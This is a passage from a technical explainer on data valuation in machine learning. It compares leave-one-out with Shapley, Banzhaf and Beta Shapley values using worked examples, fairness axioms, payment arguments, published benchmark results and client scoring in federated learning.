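Leave-one-out compares the full data set only with the same set minus one contributor. It therefore misses what that contributor would add if some of the others were also absent. This is true even when the values are exact and training has no noise.

In a new example, separate from the three hospitals, sources A, B and C supply training data for a classifier. With no data, accuracy is 0.50. A and B hold copies of the same records, which raise accuracy by 0.30 whether the developers use one copy or both. C's records add 0.10 to any combination.

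| Sources in the training set | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 0.50 |
| A, or B, or both | 0.80 |
| C | 0.60 |
| C with A, or with B, or with both | 0.90 |

Without A, accuracy stays at 0.90 because B has the same records, so A's leave-one-out value is 0. B's is also 0. C's is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. The three values add up to 0.10, although the sources together raised accuracy by 0.40, because the records that A and B share get no credit for the other 0.30.

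The Shapley value splits the credit for the shared records. A adds 0.30 if it arrives before B and nothing if it arrives after. Both orders are equally likely, so A and B each get 0.15. C gets 0.10, and the total is 0.40.

*Dealer* (2020), a design for a marketplace that sells trained models, argues against paying data owners by leave-one-out because a record with an exact copy in the data set gets a value of zero, however important its content is. Near copies have a similar effect and are far more common.

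Leave-one-out can also give too much credit. Suppose one source has only X-rays of pneumonia and another has only X-rays of healthy patients. A classifier trained on either source alone gives the same answer every time, so its accuracy on a balanced validation set is 0.50. Trained on both, it reaches 0.80. Removing either source lowers accuracy to 0.50, so each has a leave-one-out value of 0.30. These values add up to 0.60, twice the actual gain. Each source's Shapley value is 0.15.

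### When the values fall short of the total or exceed it

If contributors join one at a time, their gains on arrival always add up to the total gain, U(D) − U(∅). A contributor's leave-one-out value is what it would add if it joined last. If returns diminish, meaning that a contributor never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one inside it, each contributor adds at least as much on arrival as it would if it joined last, so the leave-one-out values add up to at most the total gain. By the same argument, they add up to at least the total gain if returns increase. Real data sets usually have some of both, so the sum can be below or above the total gain.

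Under diminishing returns, leave-one-out also gives each contributor the lowest value that any semivalue could. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) prove in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* that a contributor's average marginal contribution then never rises with the size of the set it joins. Leave-one-out uses only the marginal contribution to the largest set, which contains all the other contributors.

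In a large data set, the leave-one-out values can together miss nearly all of the gain. On the learning curve described earlier, where the loss falls towards its floor as b/n^λ, the n values add up to about λ times b/n^λ, where b/n^λ is the loss that more data could still remove. So the sum depends on how much the loss can still fall, and hardly at all on how much it has already fallen. With λ = 0.5, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples makes the sum ten times smaller, even though the model has improved.

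### Conditions on a fair value

Shapley derived his value from conditions that a fair division should meet. For data, they are:

- **Useless contributors get zero.** If a contributor never changes the utility of any set it joins, its value is 0.
- **Equals get equal values.** If two contributors would change the utility of every set of the others by the same amount, their values are the same.
- **Values add across utilities.** If the utility is the sum of two scores, such as the scores on two validation images, each value is the sum of the values for the two scores.
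- **Values sum to the total.** All the values together equal U(D) − U(∅).

Economists call these the null player, symmetry, linearity and efficiency axioms. The Shapley value is the only value that meets all four.

Ghorbani and Zou list only the first three as conditions for an equitable valuation. Leave-one-out satisfies all three as they state them, although they write that it does not. If adding a contributor never changes a set's utility, removing it from the full set doesn't either, so its leave-one-out value is 0. If two contributors are interchangeable in every set, the full set without one has the same utility as the full set without the other, so their values are equal. Leave-one-out values add across utilities because both terms of U(D) − U(D∖{i}) do.

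Ghorbani and Zou also claim that any value meeting their three conditions must be the Shapley value, up to a constant factor. Leave-one-out is a counterexample. In the three-source game, their formula gives A and C values in the ratio 3 to 2 whatever the constant is, while leave-one-out gives them 0 and 0.10. Their proof relies on Shapley's uniqueness theorem, which requires the fourth condition. Their formula contains an arbitrary constant because they don't impose that condition. Later papers, including *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026), base the uniqueness of the Shapley value on all four conditions.

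The case of the copies doesn't violate the first condition, which requires a useless contributor to get zero but allows a useful one to get zero too. The Shapley value can also be zero for a useful contributor. For example, suppose there are three sources, and one of them adds 6 points on its own, nothing when joined to either of the others, and −6 points when joined to both. Its Shapley value is 0.

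Values that meet the first three conditions are the semivalues, provided the first condition is slightly stronger: a contributor that adds the same amount c to every set must get exactly c. Wang and Jia cite a theorem that Dubey and colleagues proved in 1981, which shows that these are exactly the values that average marginal contributions with weights that depend only on set size. Kwon and Zou (2021), in *Beta Shapley*, use it to define a family of values with two parameters, α and β. The weight on sets of s others is

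$$\binom{n-1}{s}\,\frac{\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha+n-1-s,\; \beta+s)}{\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)},$$

where Beta is the beta function from calculus. With α = β = 1, all set sizes have equal weight, which gives the Shapley value. Raising α moves the weight towards small sets. Raising β moves it towards large ones, and in the limit the result is leave-one-out. The table applies several semivalues to the three sources.

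| Value | Weight on no others | Weight on one other | Weight on both others | A and B, each | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Beta Shapley, α = 1, β = 4 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Shapley | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Banzhaf | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Beta Shapley, α = 4, β = 1 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.58 |

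C has the same value under every weighting because it adds the same amount to every set. Each copy's value depends only on the weight given to sets that don't contain the other copy. The Banzhaf values happen to add up to the total gain here, but for the three hospitals they add up to 31.5 points for a gain of 30. Kwon and Zou prove that two semivalues with the same sum for every utility function must be identical, so Shapley is the only semivalue that always adds up to the total gain.

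### Does the sum matter?

Kwon and Zou argue that ranking data doesn't require Shapley's fourth condition, which says the values must add up to the total utility. Doubling every Shapley value breaks this condition but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the doubled values work just as well for finding bad examples. Wang and Jia add that utility in machine learning often has no direct connection to money, so there may be no total to divide.

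This argument shows that a wrong sum is harmless for ranking, but it doesn't show that all semivalues rank equally well. In the three-source game, leave-one-out ranks C first and Shapley ranks it last. If the developers can use only one source, they would choose A or B by the Shapley ranking and get an accuracy of 0.80, or choose C by leave-one-out and get 0.60. If they can use two, they would choose both copies by the Shapley ranking and get 0.80, or choose C and one copy by leave-one-out and get 0.90.

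The sum of the values matters more when they determine payments. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Data Value*, describe the fourth condition as budget balance. Suppose a buyer pays $1,000 for each 0.01 of accuracy gained. The three sources bring in $40,000, but payments by leave-one-out total $10,000, all to C. The two sources that need each other bring in $30,000, but payments by leave-one-out total $60,000.

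Rescaling the values so that they add up to the revenue doesn't solve the problem, because C would then get the whole $40,000. The three hospitals have leave-one-out values of 6, 4 and −4, and rescaling these to add up to the total gain of 30 points gives 30, 20 and −20. If every source has a copy, all the values are zero and remain zero after rescaling.

The Shapley value has a different weakness as a basis for payment, because it can reward suppliers for copying their own data. Hospital A adds 20 points on its own, 16 to one other hospital and 6 to both, so its Shapley value is 14. Suppose it registers the same records again under a second name. By a formula from Han and colleagues, the weights on these three contributions change from a third each to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and A's two identities together get 16.3 points. In each order in which the hospitals could join, A's first copy gets the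 credit. With more copies, the first one joins earlier on average, when fewer other hospitals are present. With enough copies, A's total approaches 20.

Submitting an extra copy of A's records reduces A's leave-one-out value from 6 to 0. The Banzhaf value stays at 14.5 after one extra copy and falls with more. Han and colleagues prove that under diminishing returns, one extra copy never lowers a player's total Shapley payoff and leaves its Banzhaf payoff unchanged. But leave-one-out puts honest suppliers at risk, since a rival who obtains A's records and submits them too can reduce A's payment to zero.

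If the developers know which source is the copy, they can value the two differently. Zheng and colleagues propose valuing contributions in the order they enter the production process, and applying the Shapley value only among those that enter together. If B's records come from A's, for example through automatic augmentation, A and C enter first and get 0.30 and 0.10. B enters last and gets 0, because it adds nothing to them. This is the same as B's leave-one-out value, but A keeps full credit for the shared records.

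### Predicting what an example adds to other data

A developer may want to know which of two examples would be more useful in some future data set. Wu and colleagues call a value order-preserving for two examples with different values if

$$\big(v(i) - v(j)\big)\;\mathbb{E}\big[U(T\cup\{i\}) - U(T\cup\{j\})\big] > 0,$$

where T is a random set of other examples. In words, the example with the higher value also adds more to a random set on average. They prove that for a nearest-neighbour classifier and one validation example, the Shapley value is order-preserving for every pair. For leave-one-out, they prove it only for pairs in which both examples are among the K nearest neighbours.

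The proof compares what i and j would add to T. Let i be the nearer of the two.

1. If T already has K examples nearer than both, neither gets a vote, so there is no difference.
2. If the K-th nearest example in T lies between i and j, only i gets a vote.
3. If the K-th nearest example in T is farther away than both, either one would get a vote, and the utilities differ by 1/K if one label matches the validation example and the other doesn't.

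When the labels differ, the second and third cases favor either the example with the matching label or neither. Because of the recursion, Shapley values are higher for a matching example than for a non-matching one at any distance. Leave-one-out gives zero to every example beyond the K nearest. Among the five X-rays in the earlier example, the first matches and the fifth doesn't, but both have a leave-one-out value of 0.

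In this theorem, leave-one-out gives many pairs of examples the same value even though their contributions differ, but it never ranks a pair in the wrong order. When two examples have different labels and different leave-one-out values, the matching example always has the higher value.

With several validation examples, the theorem's guarantee covers a pair of training examples only if the two rank in the same order for every validation example. A pneumonia X-ray and a healthy one can't meet this condition if the validation set contains both kinds of patient, because each shares a label with only some of the patients. So for any realistic validation set, the theorem doesn't cover pairs with different labels, which are the pairs it handles best when there is only one validation example.

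Wu and colleagues say the property is difficult to analyse for other models. They also compared nearest-neighbour Shapley values with estimates of a neural network's own Shapley values, using 1,000 images of handwritten digits. The rank correlation was only 0.08, so a guarantee for nearest neighbours gives little assurance about a neural network.

### Comparing whole data sets

Developers often choose between sets of data by adding up the individual values in each. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* that, without assumptions about the utility, no method that uses only the Shapley values can compare two data sets more reliably than guessing. This is because n values summarise 2ⁿ − 1 utilities, so many different utility functions produce the same values.

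Their example has three clients and a validation set that covers three kinds of data equally. In the first situation, each client holds a different kind, so any two clients together reach an accuracy of 2/3. In the second, clients 1 and 2 both hold the first two kinds and client 3 holds the third. Clients 1 and 2 still reach only 2/3, but clients 1 and 3 reach 1. All three clients have a Shapley value of 1/3 in both situations, so the values don't show that clients 1 and 3 are a better pair than clients 1 and 2 in the second.

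Leave-one-out does tell these two situations apart, with values of 1/3 each in the first and 0, 0 and 1/3 in the second. But Wang and colleagues show that their result also holds for leave-one-out, which can give the same values in very different cases. For example, three copies of an excellent data set each have a value of zero, and so do three useless data sets.

These are worst-case results over all possible utilities, including many that no real learning algorithm would produce. Wang and colleagues also prove that the k examples with the highest Shapley values form the best set of size k under two conditions. The data must consist of k clean examples and some bad ones, and replacing a bad example with a clean one must never lower the utility of any set.

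Under the same assumption, a bad example can never have a higher leave-one-out value than a clean one. If both are removed, adding back the clean one gives at least as high a utility as adding back the bad one, so removing only the clean one lowers utility at least as much as removing only the bad one. But the two values may be equal even if the clean example is much more useful in smaller sets. Training noise then determines their order, so the bad example may be ranked higher.

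### Removing groups

Adding up leave-one-out values also doesn't reliably predict what happens when several contributors leave. In the three-source game, A and B each have a value of 0, but removing both lowers accuracy from 0.90 to 0.60. For the two sources that need each other, the sum is too large, at 0.60 when only 0.30 can be lost. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that related training examples usually influence a prediction as a group, with a total effect much larger than the sum of their individual effects.

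In least squares, removing a group of records can change the model far more than the sum of their leave-one-out effects. Suppose a regression includes k identical records, each with leverage h and residual e. Removing one changes the coefficients by e/(1 − h) times a fixed vector, and removing all k changes them by ke/(1 − kh) times the same vector. If ten patients with a rare condition have identical records, each with a leverage of 0.09, removing all ten has about 9 times the summed effect of removing each one separately. Together, the ten records almost entirely determine how the model treats the condition, but removing any one has little effect because the other nine remain.

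Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested how much this matters in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. For each of five data sets, they chose 1,700 groups, mostly of similar examples, that each contained between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. They removed each group, refitted a logistic regression, and compared the change with the sum of its examples' influence scores. The sums generally underestimated the true effects, often by a lot, but ranked the groups well, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. Koh and colleagues also constructed counterexamples in which this relationship fails, so it seems to depend on features of real data sets rather than follow from the mathematics.

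Summed scores for single examples can be a poor guide to the effect of removing a group. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) removed groups of examples chosen for their similarity and retrained from scratch, using six combinations of data set and model. The summed scores ranked groups well for handwritten digits but hardly better than chance in the harder cases. Adding a term for each pair of examples raised the correlation with the retraining results by as much as 0.67.

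Their formula for logistic regression also shows which examples overlap. Two examples with similar features are largely redundant if they have the same label, but complementary if their labels differ, because together they show where the boundary between the classes lies.

Ignoring these overlaps can make a selection worse than random. Heo and colleagues chose 13,534 examples from a pool of about 270,000 to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Choosing the examples with the highest individual influence scores gave an average result of 57.3 over seven tasks, compared with 63.0 for a random choice and 66.9 for a choice that included the pairwise terms. In a smaller experiment with handwritten digits, the highest-scoring images came from only a few classes. These scores only approximate leave-one-out, but exact values would miss the overlaps too, because near copies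 of a useful example get similar scores.

The same pattern appears with exact retraining. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (2022) compared leave-one-out with other methods on tabular data. For each method, it removed the examples ranked as most influential on a prediction, then retrained the model. Leave-one-out was good at finding the single most influential example but poor at finding the most influential set.

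### What one withdrawal costs

All these failures come from using leave-one-out to predict what happens with other data sets or when several sources leave at once. When one source leaves the actual data set, leave-one-out gives the correct change in accuracy by definition. If source A asks the developers to delete its records, accuracy stays at 0.90, as its leave-one-out value of 0 predicts, whereas its Shapley value of 0.15 would wrongly predict a drop of that size.

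Shapley values can even have the wrong sign for deciding whether to keep a client. Hospital C has a Shapley value of 4 points, yet accuracy rises by 4 points when C leaves, so a consortium that kept C because of its Shapley value would have a worse model.

A patient's deletion request is the same kind of event, once the hospital has averaged out the training noise. But the other values may change after each deletion, so the hospital can't keep reusing the old ones. For example, once A has left, B's value rises from 0 to 0.30 because nobody else has B's records any more.

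An economic argument also supports leave-one-out. In a Clarke mechanism, a participant's payment is the difference that their presence makes to everyone else. If the buyer's benefit is proportional to accuracy and the other suppliers stay in any case, a supplier's payment is its leave-one-out value converted into money. Suppose sharing its records costs a hospital as much as 5 points of accuracy are worth. If its leave-one-out value is 4 points, staying out is better for both the hospital and the group as a whole, and if the value is 6, joining is better for both. A payment based on the Shapley value lacks this property because it might attract a hospital whose records cost more to share than the value they add.

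The payments don't have to add up to the revenue. When they exceed it, as they do for the two sources that need each other, someone has to cover the deficit. Copies are less of a problem than they first appear, because if A and B both earn nothing, one of them has a reason to leave, and the other then earns the full 0.30.

Another argument for leave-one-out is that the Shapley value averages over many data sets smaller than anyone would train on. For a hospital with 1,000 patient records, a tenth of the weight falls on sets of fewer than 100 records and half on sets of fewer than 500. Covert and colleagues' results for photographs support this objection, since the examples that helped small training sets most were not the ones that helped large sets most.

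Zheng and colleagues make a related objection about AI models built in stages. The ordinary Shapley value includes orders that can't occur, such as synthetic data arriving before the data it was generated from. In their experiments, ignoring such dependencies shifted value from useful original data to redundant derived data.

Kwon and Zou argue for looking at small sets anyway, because differences between examples are easier to see there. They flipped 10% of the labels in data sets of 200 examples and compared the average contributions of mislabelled and correctly labelled examples at each set size. The gap was clear in small sets, but beyond about 150 examples the confidence bands overlapped on every data set. This is a good argument for using small sets to find wrong labels, since a label is wrong whatever the size of the data set, but it doesn't help the hospital predict what will happen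 when a patient leaves.

A more serious problem for the defence is that people sell data to buyers who already have data of their own. Ghorbani, Kim and Zou (2020) point out in *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* that a value calculated within the seller's data set may not hold in the buyer's, especially if the buyer has much less data. They propose to value an example by its average contribution to random data sets of random size, drawn from the same population. They object to Shapley values for a fixed data set, but the objection applies even more to leave-one-out, which depends on a single set. If a seller holds both A's and B's records, leave-one-out gives A's a value of 0, but a buyer who has neither would gain 0.30 from them.

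## Does it rank data worse than Shapley-based values in practice?

Leave-one-out ranks data worse than Shapley-based values in most published tests, often by a wide margin. Shapley-based values usually find bad and helpful examples much better than chance, while leave-one-out often does little better than a random ranking. But nearly all of these tests use a few hundred to a few thousand examples with artificial errors, and some allow many more training runs for Shapley values than for leave-one-out. In a few tests, leave-one-out does as well as Shapley-based values or better.

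Nobody knows the true value of a training example, so researchers judge a ranking by how useful it is. They look for mislabelled examples at the bottom, remove or add data in ranked order, give higher-ranked examples more weight in training, or use the ranking to adapt a model to a new kind of data.

### Finding mislabelled examples

In this test, researchers change the labels of some randomly chosen training examples, compute every example's value, and check whether the relabeled examples have the lowest values. A hospital could use such a ranking to decide which X-rays a radiologist should reread first.

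In 2019, Ghorbani and Zou tested how quickly each method finds mislabelled training examples for three models. One was a naive Bayes spam filter trained on 3,000 emails, 600 of them mislabelled. The others were a logistic regression on 1,000 photographs of flowers and a small neural network on 1,000 images of clothes, each with 100 wrong labels. They checked the examples from the lowest value upwards and found the wrong labels fastest with Shapley values on all three models. Leave-one-out worked reasonably well for the logistic regression, but for the other two it was about as good as checking examples in random order. Training noise can't explain the result for the spam filter, because naive Bayes only counts words and gives the same model every time from the same data.

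Wang and Jia used neural networks on 13 data sets. They changed 10% of the labels and flagged the 10% of examples with the lowest values. Because the number of flagged examples equals the number of wrong labels, the F1 score is the share of wrong labels found. Random flagging would find a tenth of them, so it would score about 0.1.

| Data set | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
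| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.086 | 0.152 | 0.220 |
| Fraud (card payments) | 0.157 | 0.650 | 0.470 |
| CPU (computer activity) | 0.107 | 0.460 | 0.350 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.165 | 0.135 | 0.193 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 0.164 | 0.135 | 0.156 |
| Average of all 13 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

The Fraud data set had 200 examples, 20 of them mislabelled. Leave-one-out found about 3 of the 20, the Banzhaf value 9 and the Shapley value 13. Leave-one-out beat the Shapley value on two image sets, but the differences were small enough to be chance, and every method found less than a fifth of the wrong labels.

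*OpenDataVal* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) compared eleven valuation methods in one software package, using logistic regression on 1,000 training examples from each of nine data sets, with 50 repetitions. Leave-one-out did about as well as random values at detecting both wrong labels and examples with noise added to their features. To flag examples, a clustering algorithm split the values into a high and a low group, which changes the score expected from guessing. If a random ranking puts half the examples in the low group and 20% of labels are wrong, its F1 score is 2 × 0.2 × 0.5/(0.2 + 0.5) = 0.29, so scores from this benchmark aren't comparable with those in the table.

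Data-OOB was the best method for finding wrong labels. It trains many models on random samples of the data and scores each example by how often the models that didn't train on it predict its label. On one data set with 20% wrong labels, Data-OOB scored 0.65 and the nearest-neighbour Shapley value scored 0.53. Data-OOB is close to leave-one-out cross-validation, since it also tests models on examples they haven't seen. So leaving examples out can be a good way to find wrong labels, provided that the models are tested on the omitted examples and not on a validation set.

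### Removing and adding data

Removing the top examples in a good ranking should lower accuracy quickly, and removing the bottom ones should do little harm or even help. Ghorbani and Zou tested this with a model that predicts breast or skin cancer, using 1,000 patients from the UK Biobank medical database. Accuracy fell as they removed the patients with the highest Shapley values and rose as they removed those with the lowest.

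They also used the values to choose new patients. They trained a second model to predict a patient's value from the patient's measurements and diagnosis, then applied it to 2,000 candidates. Adding the candidates with the highest predicted Shapley values raised accuracy faster than adding candidates chosen by leave-one-out or at random. This test puts leave-one-out at a greater disadvantage than the removal test does, because the second model can learn only from consistent patterns in the values, and leave-one-out values for single patients are mostly very small.

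Jiang and colleagues removed the most valuable examples first in one test, and in another they started with no data and added the least valuable first. In both, the better ranking is the one that keeps accuracy low. Their summary of the benchmark compares each method with random values:

| Method | Wrong labels | Noisy features | Removing data | Adding data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | no better | no better | better | better |
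| Shapley | better | better | much better | much better |
| Banzhaf | no better | no better | better | better |
| Data-OOB | much better | better | no better | much better |

In the removal test, leave-one-out did only slightly better than random values, and Data-OOB often did worse than random. Data-OOB was the best at finding wrong labels, though, so a method that finds harmful examples doesn't necessarily find the most helpful ones.

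The order of removal also affects which method looks best. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) points out that Ghorbani and Zou emphasised removing low-value data, while Jiang and colleagues emphasised removing high-value data. Shapley-based methods tend to do better when high-value data is removed first, and methods like Data-OOB when low-value data is removed first.

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues also found that neither leave-one-out nor random values worked well for choosing which data to remove or add for nearest-neighbour classifiers. Some methods found more of the planted wrong labels than their own Banzhaf method did, but many of those labels had little effect on accuracy. Correcting the examples that the Banzhaf method flagged raised accuracy considerably.

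### Reweighting

Developers can train on valuable examples more often instead of removing data. Wang and Jia rescaled each method's values to between 0 and 1 and used them as weights when training a neural network. Averaged over their 13 data sets, accuracy was 76.1% with leave-one-out weights, 76.9% with Shapley weights and 77.8% with Banzhaf weights. Equal weights for all examples also gave 76.1%, so leave-one-out weights made no difference on average.

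The accuracy gap between leave-one-out and Shapley weights is small and varies by data set. Shapley weights gave higher accuracy on eight data sets, leave-one-out weights on four, and the two tied on one. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy was 58.4% with leave-one-out weights, 58.1% with Shapley weights and 58.6% with equal weights. On CPU, it was 89.7%, 89.4% and 89.5%, respectively. On CIFAR-10, leave-one-out weights reached 61.8% and Shapley weights 63.5%.

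On the Fraud data, the Shapley value found 13 of the 20 wrong labels in the earlier test, but its weights gave 89.9% accuracy, below the 90.6% for equal weights. The Banzhaf value found fewer wrong labels, but its weights gave 92.3% accuracy.

### Adapting to new data

Training data sometimes differ from the data the model will be used on. Developers can then compute each training example's value on a validation set that matches the intended use, and drop the examples that score badly.

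In a 2019 experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. They computed each image's value on 1,000 digits from another collection, USPS, kept only the images with a positive value, retrained, and measured accuracy on 1,000 other USPS digits. They then repeated the experiment with the two collections swapped.

| Training images kept | MNIST to USPS | USPS to MNIST |
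|---|---|---|
| All | 31.70% | 23.35% |
| Positive leave-one-out value | 29.40% | 23.53% |
| Positive Shapley value, estimated by sampling | 44.90% | 29.55% |
| Positive nearest-neighbour leave-one-out value | 37.40% | 24.50% |
| Positive nearest-neighbour Shapley value | 47.00% | 29.80% |

If each figure comes from a single test on 1,000 digits, it has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The drop from 31.70% to 29.40% could therefore be chance, but the gap of more than 15 points between leave-one-out and sampled Shapley values is too large to be chance.

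Part of the gap may come from the rule for keeping images, which discards images with a value of exactly zero along with the harmful ones. Leave-one-out values based on accuracy are often zero, so the final model for leave-one-out may have been trained on far fewer images. Keeping images with zero value, or the same number of images for every method, would have separated the quality of the ranking from the effect of the cut-off.

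Wu and colleagues report similar results for other tasks, such as shrinking a data set without losing accuracy and choosing new data to label. They also found that leave-one-out values for nearest-neighbour models were about as useful as random values with features from each of five pretrained networks.

### What the comparisons control for

The methods are rarely compared using the same number of trainings. For the tests on 13 data sets, Wang and Jia used 100,000 trainings each for the Shapley and Banzhaf values, but they give no figure for leave-one-out. That many trainings would be enough to repeat leave-one-out almost 500 times with 200 examples. Jiang and colleagues' software uses at least 300 random orders for the Shapley value, each with up to 1,000 trainings, while leave-one-out takes 1,001 trainings in total. They limited the Banzhaf value to 1,000 trainings, and in their benchmark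 it was no better than random at finding wrong labels. The difference in trainings may be why the Banzhaf value did so much better in Wang and Jia's tests, although the models and data sets also differ.

More training runs don't always fix leave-one-out's rankings. In Wang and Jia's test of training noise on CIFAR-10, leave-one-out used as many training runs as the other two values, and its rankings still hardly agreed between seeds. In Jiang and colleagues' benchmark, a larger budget wouldn't have helped leave-one-out, because retraining logistic regression to convergence gives the same model each time.

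The choice of utility probably hurt leave-one-out more in that benchmark. Jiang and colleagues measured accuracy on 100 validation examples, so it could change only in steps of 1 percentage point. Suppose that removing a typical record changes each predicted probability by 0.1 percentage points, and that the predictions are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. An answer changes only if its probability crosses 50%, which would happen for about 1 in 1,000 predictions. With 100 validation examples, about nine out of ten records would change no answer and get a value of exactly zero, so their order would be arbitrary. Shapley values have far fewer ties because they include what a record adds to small training sets, where it changes more answers. Using the loss as the utility would have been fairer to leave-one-out.

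This could also explain why leave-one-out worked reasonably well for Ghorbani and Zou's logistic regression, which they scored on 1,000 validation examples, but not for Jiang and colleagues' logistic regression. It doesn't explain why leave-one-out failed on the spam filter, which also had 1,000 validation examples.

The tests also differ in how much chance variation they measure. Jiang and colleagues independently repeated each experiment 50 times. Wang and Jia's error bars reflect only the randomness of training, so they don't show how much the results would change with a different sample of 200 records or a different set of 20 wrong labels.

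All of these data sets are small because computing Shapley values requires training the model so many times. For the same reason, *Losing is for Cherishing* (2025) still valued only 1,000 examples from each data set. Leave-one-out is also slow with large models. With 1,000 photographs of faces and an 18-layer network, Wu and colleagues could compute neither leave-one-out nor sampled Shapley values within their three-hour limit. The results are therefore weak evidence about data sets with a million examples, where only approximations of either value are practical.

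Finally, the wrong labels are artificial. Researchers change the labels of randomly chosen examples, so an obvious case of pneumonia is as likely to get the wrong label as a doubtful one. Radiologists' mistakes probably concentrate on doubtful cases, where wrong labels are harder for any valuation method to tell from correct ones.

### Shapley values can also fail

Artificial errors also favor the Shapley value in particular. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* reports that earlier work found it selects data well when the data set contains noisy or low-quality examples. In their 2024 paper on data selection, Wang and colleagues observed that its results were inconsistent across published studies. They proved that it can do no better than random selection in the worst case, but they also identified a class of utilities for which it always selects the best data. In this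 class, each example has a fixed score, and the utility of a set depends only on the sum of its scores and never falls as the sum rises.

Exact leave-one-out values give the same ranking for such a utility if it always rises with the sum, because removing an example with a higher score then lowers the utility more. The rankings differ when the utility levels off. Suppose three examples have scores of 3, 2 and 1, and the utility is the sum of the scores up to a maximum of 4. Removing the first example lowers the utility from 4 to 3, but removing either of the others leaves it at 4, so the leave-one-out values are 1, 0 and 0. The Shapley values are 2.17, 1.17 and 0.67, which give the correct order. Accuracy often levels off as a data set grows, and leave-one-out then can't distinguish most of the examples, even without training noise.

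With other utilities, the Shapley value can rank data poorly. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, a tenth of the 10,000 training images were watermarks, unusual images with chosen labels that let an owner prove that a model is theirs. They expected the watermarks to have low values, but ordinary images also had low scores on some validation images, and each image's average score didn't separate the two groups. They got good results only by using each image's highest score on any validation image instead.

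The nearest-neighbour Shapley value did best in most of Wu and colleagues' tests, although it barely agreed with a neural network's own Shapley values. Gradient Shapley agreed even less, with a rank correlation of 0.024, which is indistinguishable from zero. These methods' success therefore suggests that their scores are useful, but not that exact Shapley values would be equally useful.

*A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* compared leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf values on nine tabular data sets after filling in missing entries in different ways. On a data set of diabetes patients, the leave-one-out rankings from two different ways of handling the gaps were usually negatively correlated, while the Shapley and Banzhaf rankings were usually positively correlated. But the Shapley rankings weren't stable either. On another data set, the Shapley rankings from two ways of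 handling the gaps put only about two-thirds of pairs of examples in the same order.

The same paper removed the fifth of the data with the lowest values and checked whether rare classes became rarer. They did in nearly every case with the two Shapley estimators and in about half with leave-one-out. This is weak evidence in favor of leave-one-out, because removing data at random would also make the classes less balanced about half the time. In the data set where 91.3% of examples belonged to one class, the Shapley estimators gave the rarer class lower values, so a developer who used them to clean the data would remove many examples of the class that was already scarce.

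The paper proposes that developers who publish data values also publish a "DValCard", a short document that lists the valuation method, learning algorithm, validation data and preprocessing. Its sample card covers a Shapley estimate for handwritten digits. Accuracy fell when the developers kept only the 80% of examples with the highest values, and the card includes a warning against using the values to select data.

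Some newer comparisons omit leave-one-out. *KAIROS* (2025), for example, tests a new method on Jiang and colleagues' benchmark against Data-OOB, the nearest-neighbour Shapley value and two others. The omission is understandable because leave-one-out did so poorly in earlier tests, but it leaves less evidence on how leave-one-out would do with a finer-grained utility and the same number of training runs as the other methods.

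## How is it used to score clients in federated learning?

In federated learning, participants called clients train a shared model without sharing their data. Hospitals, for example, often can't send patient records to one another, so each hospital trains the model on its own records and sends only its version to a central server, which combines the versions. The clients can be thousands of phones or a handful of organisations.

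Leave-one-out can score a client the same way it scores a single record. In federated learning, though, the name can mean either repeating the whole training without the client or removing the client from a single round of training. These two calculations can give opposite results.

### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm is federated averaging. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Individual Clients in Federated Learning* (Xue, Niu and colleagues, 2020) describes a round of it as follows.

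1. The server picks the clients that will take part and sends them the current model, $w_{t-1}$.
2. Each client k trains this model for a few steps on its own data, which gives a local model $w_t^k$.
3. The clients send back their local models, and the server averages them. Client k's weight, $p_k$, is its share of the participants' training examples:

$$w_t = \sum_k p_k\, w_t^k.$$

The next round starts from $w_t$.

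Suppose three clinics, X, Y and Z, have equal amounts of data and train a model with a single parameter, which starts at 0. Local training moves the parameter halfway towards the value that best fits the clinic's own data, which is 2 for X and Y and 6 for Z. In the first round, X and Y send back 1 and Z sends back 3, so the average is 1.67. The best value for the validation data is 2, and the utility is the negative squared distance between the parameter and that value. The utility after one round is −0.11.

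### Leaving a client out of the training or out of a round

The first calculation is ordinary leave-one-out with the client as the contributor. With all three clinics, training settles at 3.33, the average of 2, 2 and 6, and the utility is −1.78. Without Z, it settles at 2 and the utility is 0. Z's value is the difference, −1.78, so including Z harms the model.

Scoring K clients this way takes K + 1 complete trainings, and all the remaining clients must take part in each rerun. Xue and colleagues consider this far too inefficient and note that phones have limited computing power and aren't always online.

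The second calculation uses the local models that the server already has. In round t, the server averages them again without client i and tests the result. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fair, Robust and Efficient Client Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, define the score as the utility of the round's model minus the utility of the model without client i. The model without client i can mean two things, however. If the server rescales the other clients' weights so that they add up to 1, it is

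$$w_t^{-i} = \frac{w_t - p_i\, w_t^i}{1-p_i}.$$

Without rescaling, the server only subtracts the client's weighted update:

$$w_t - p_i\,(w_t^i - w_{t-1}).$$

This is the model that would result if client i had done no training and sent back the model it received.

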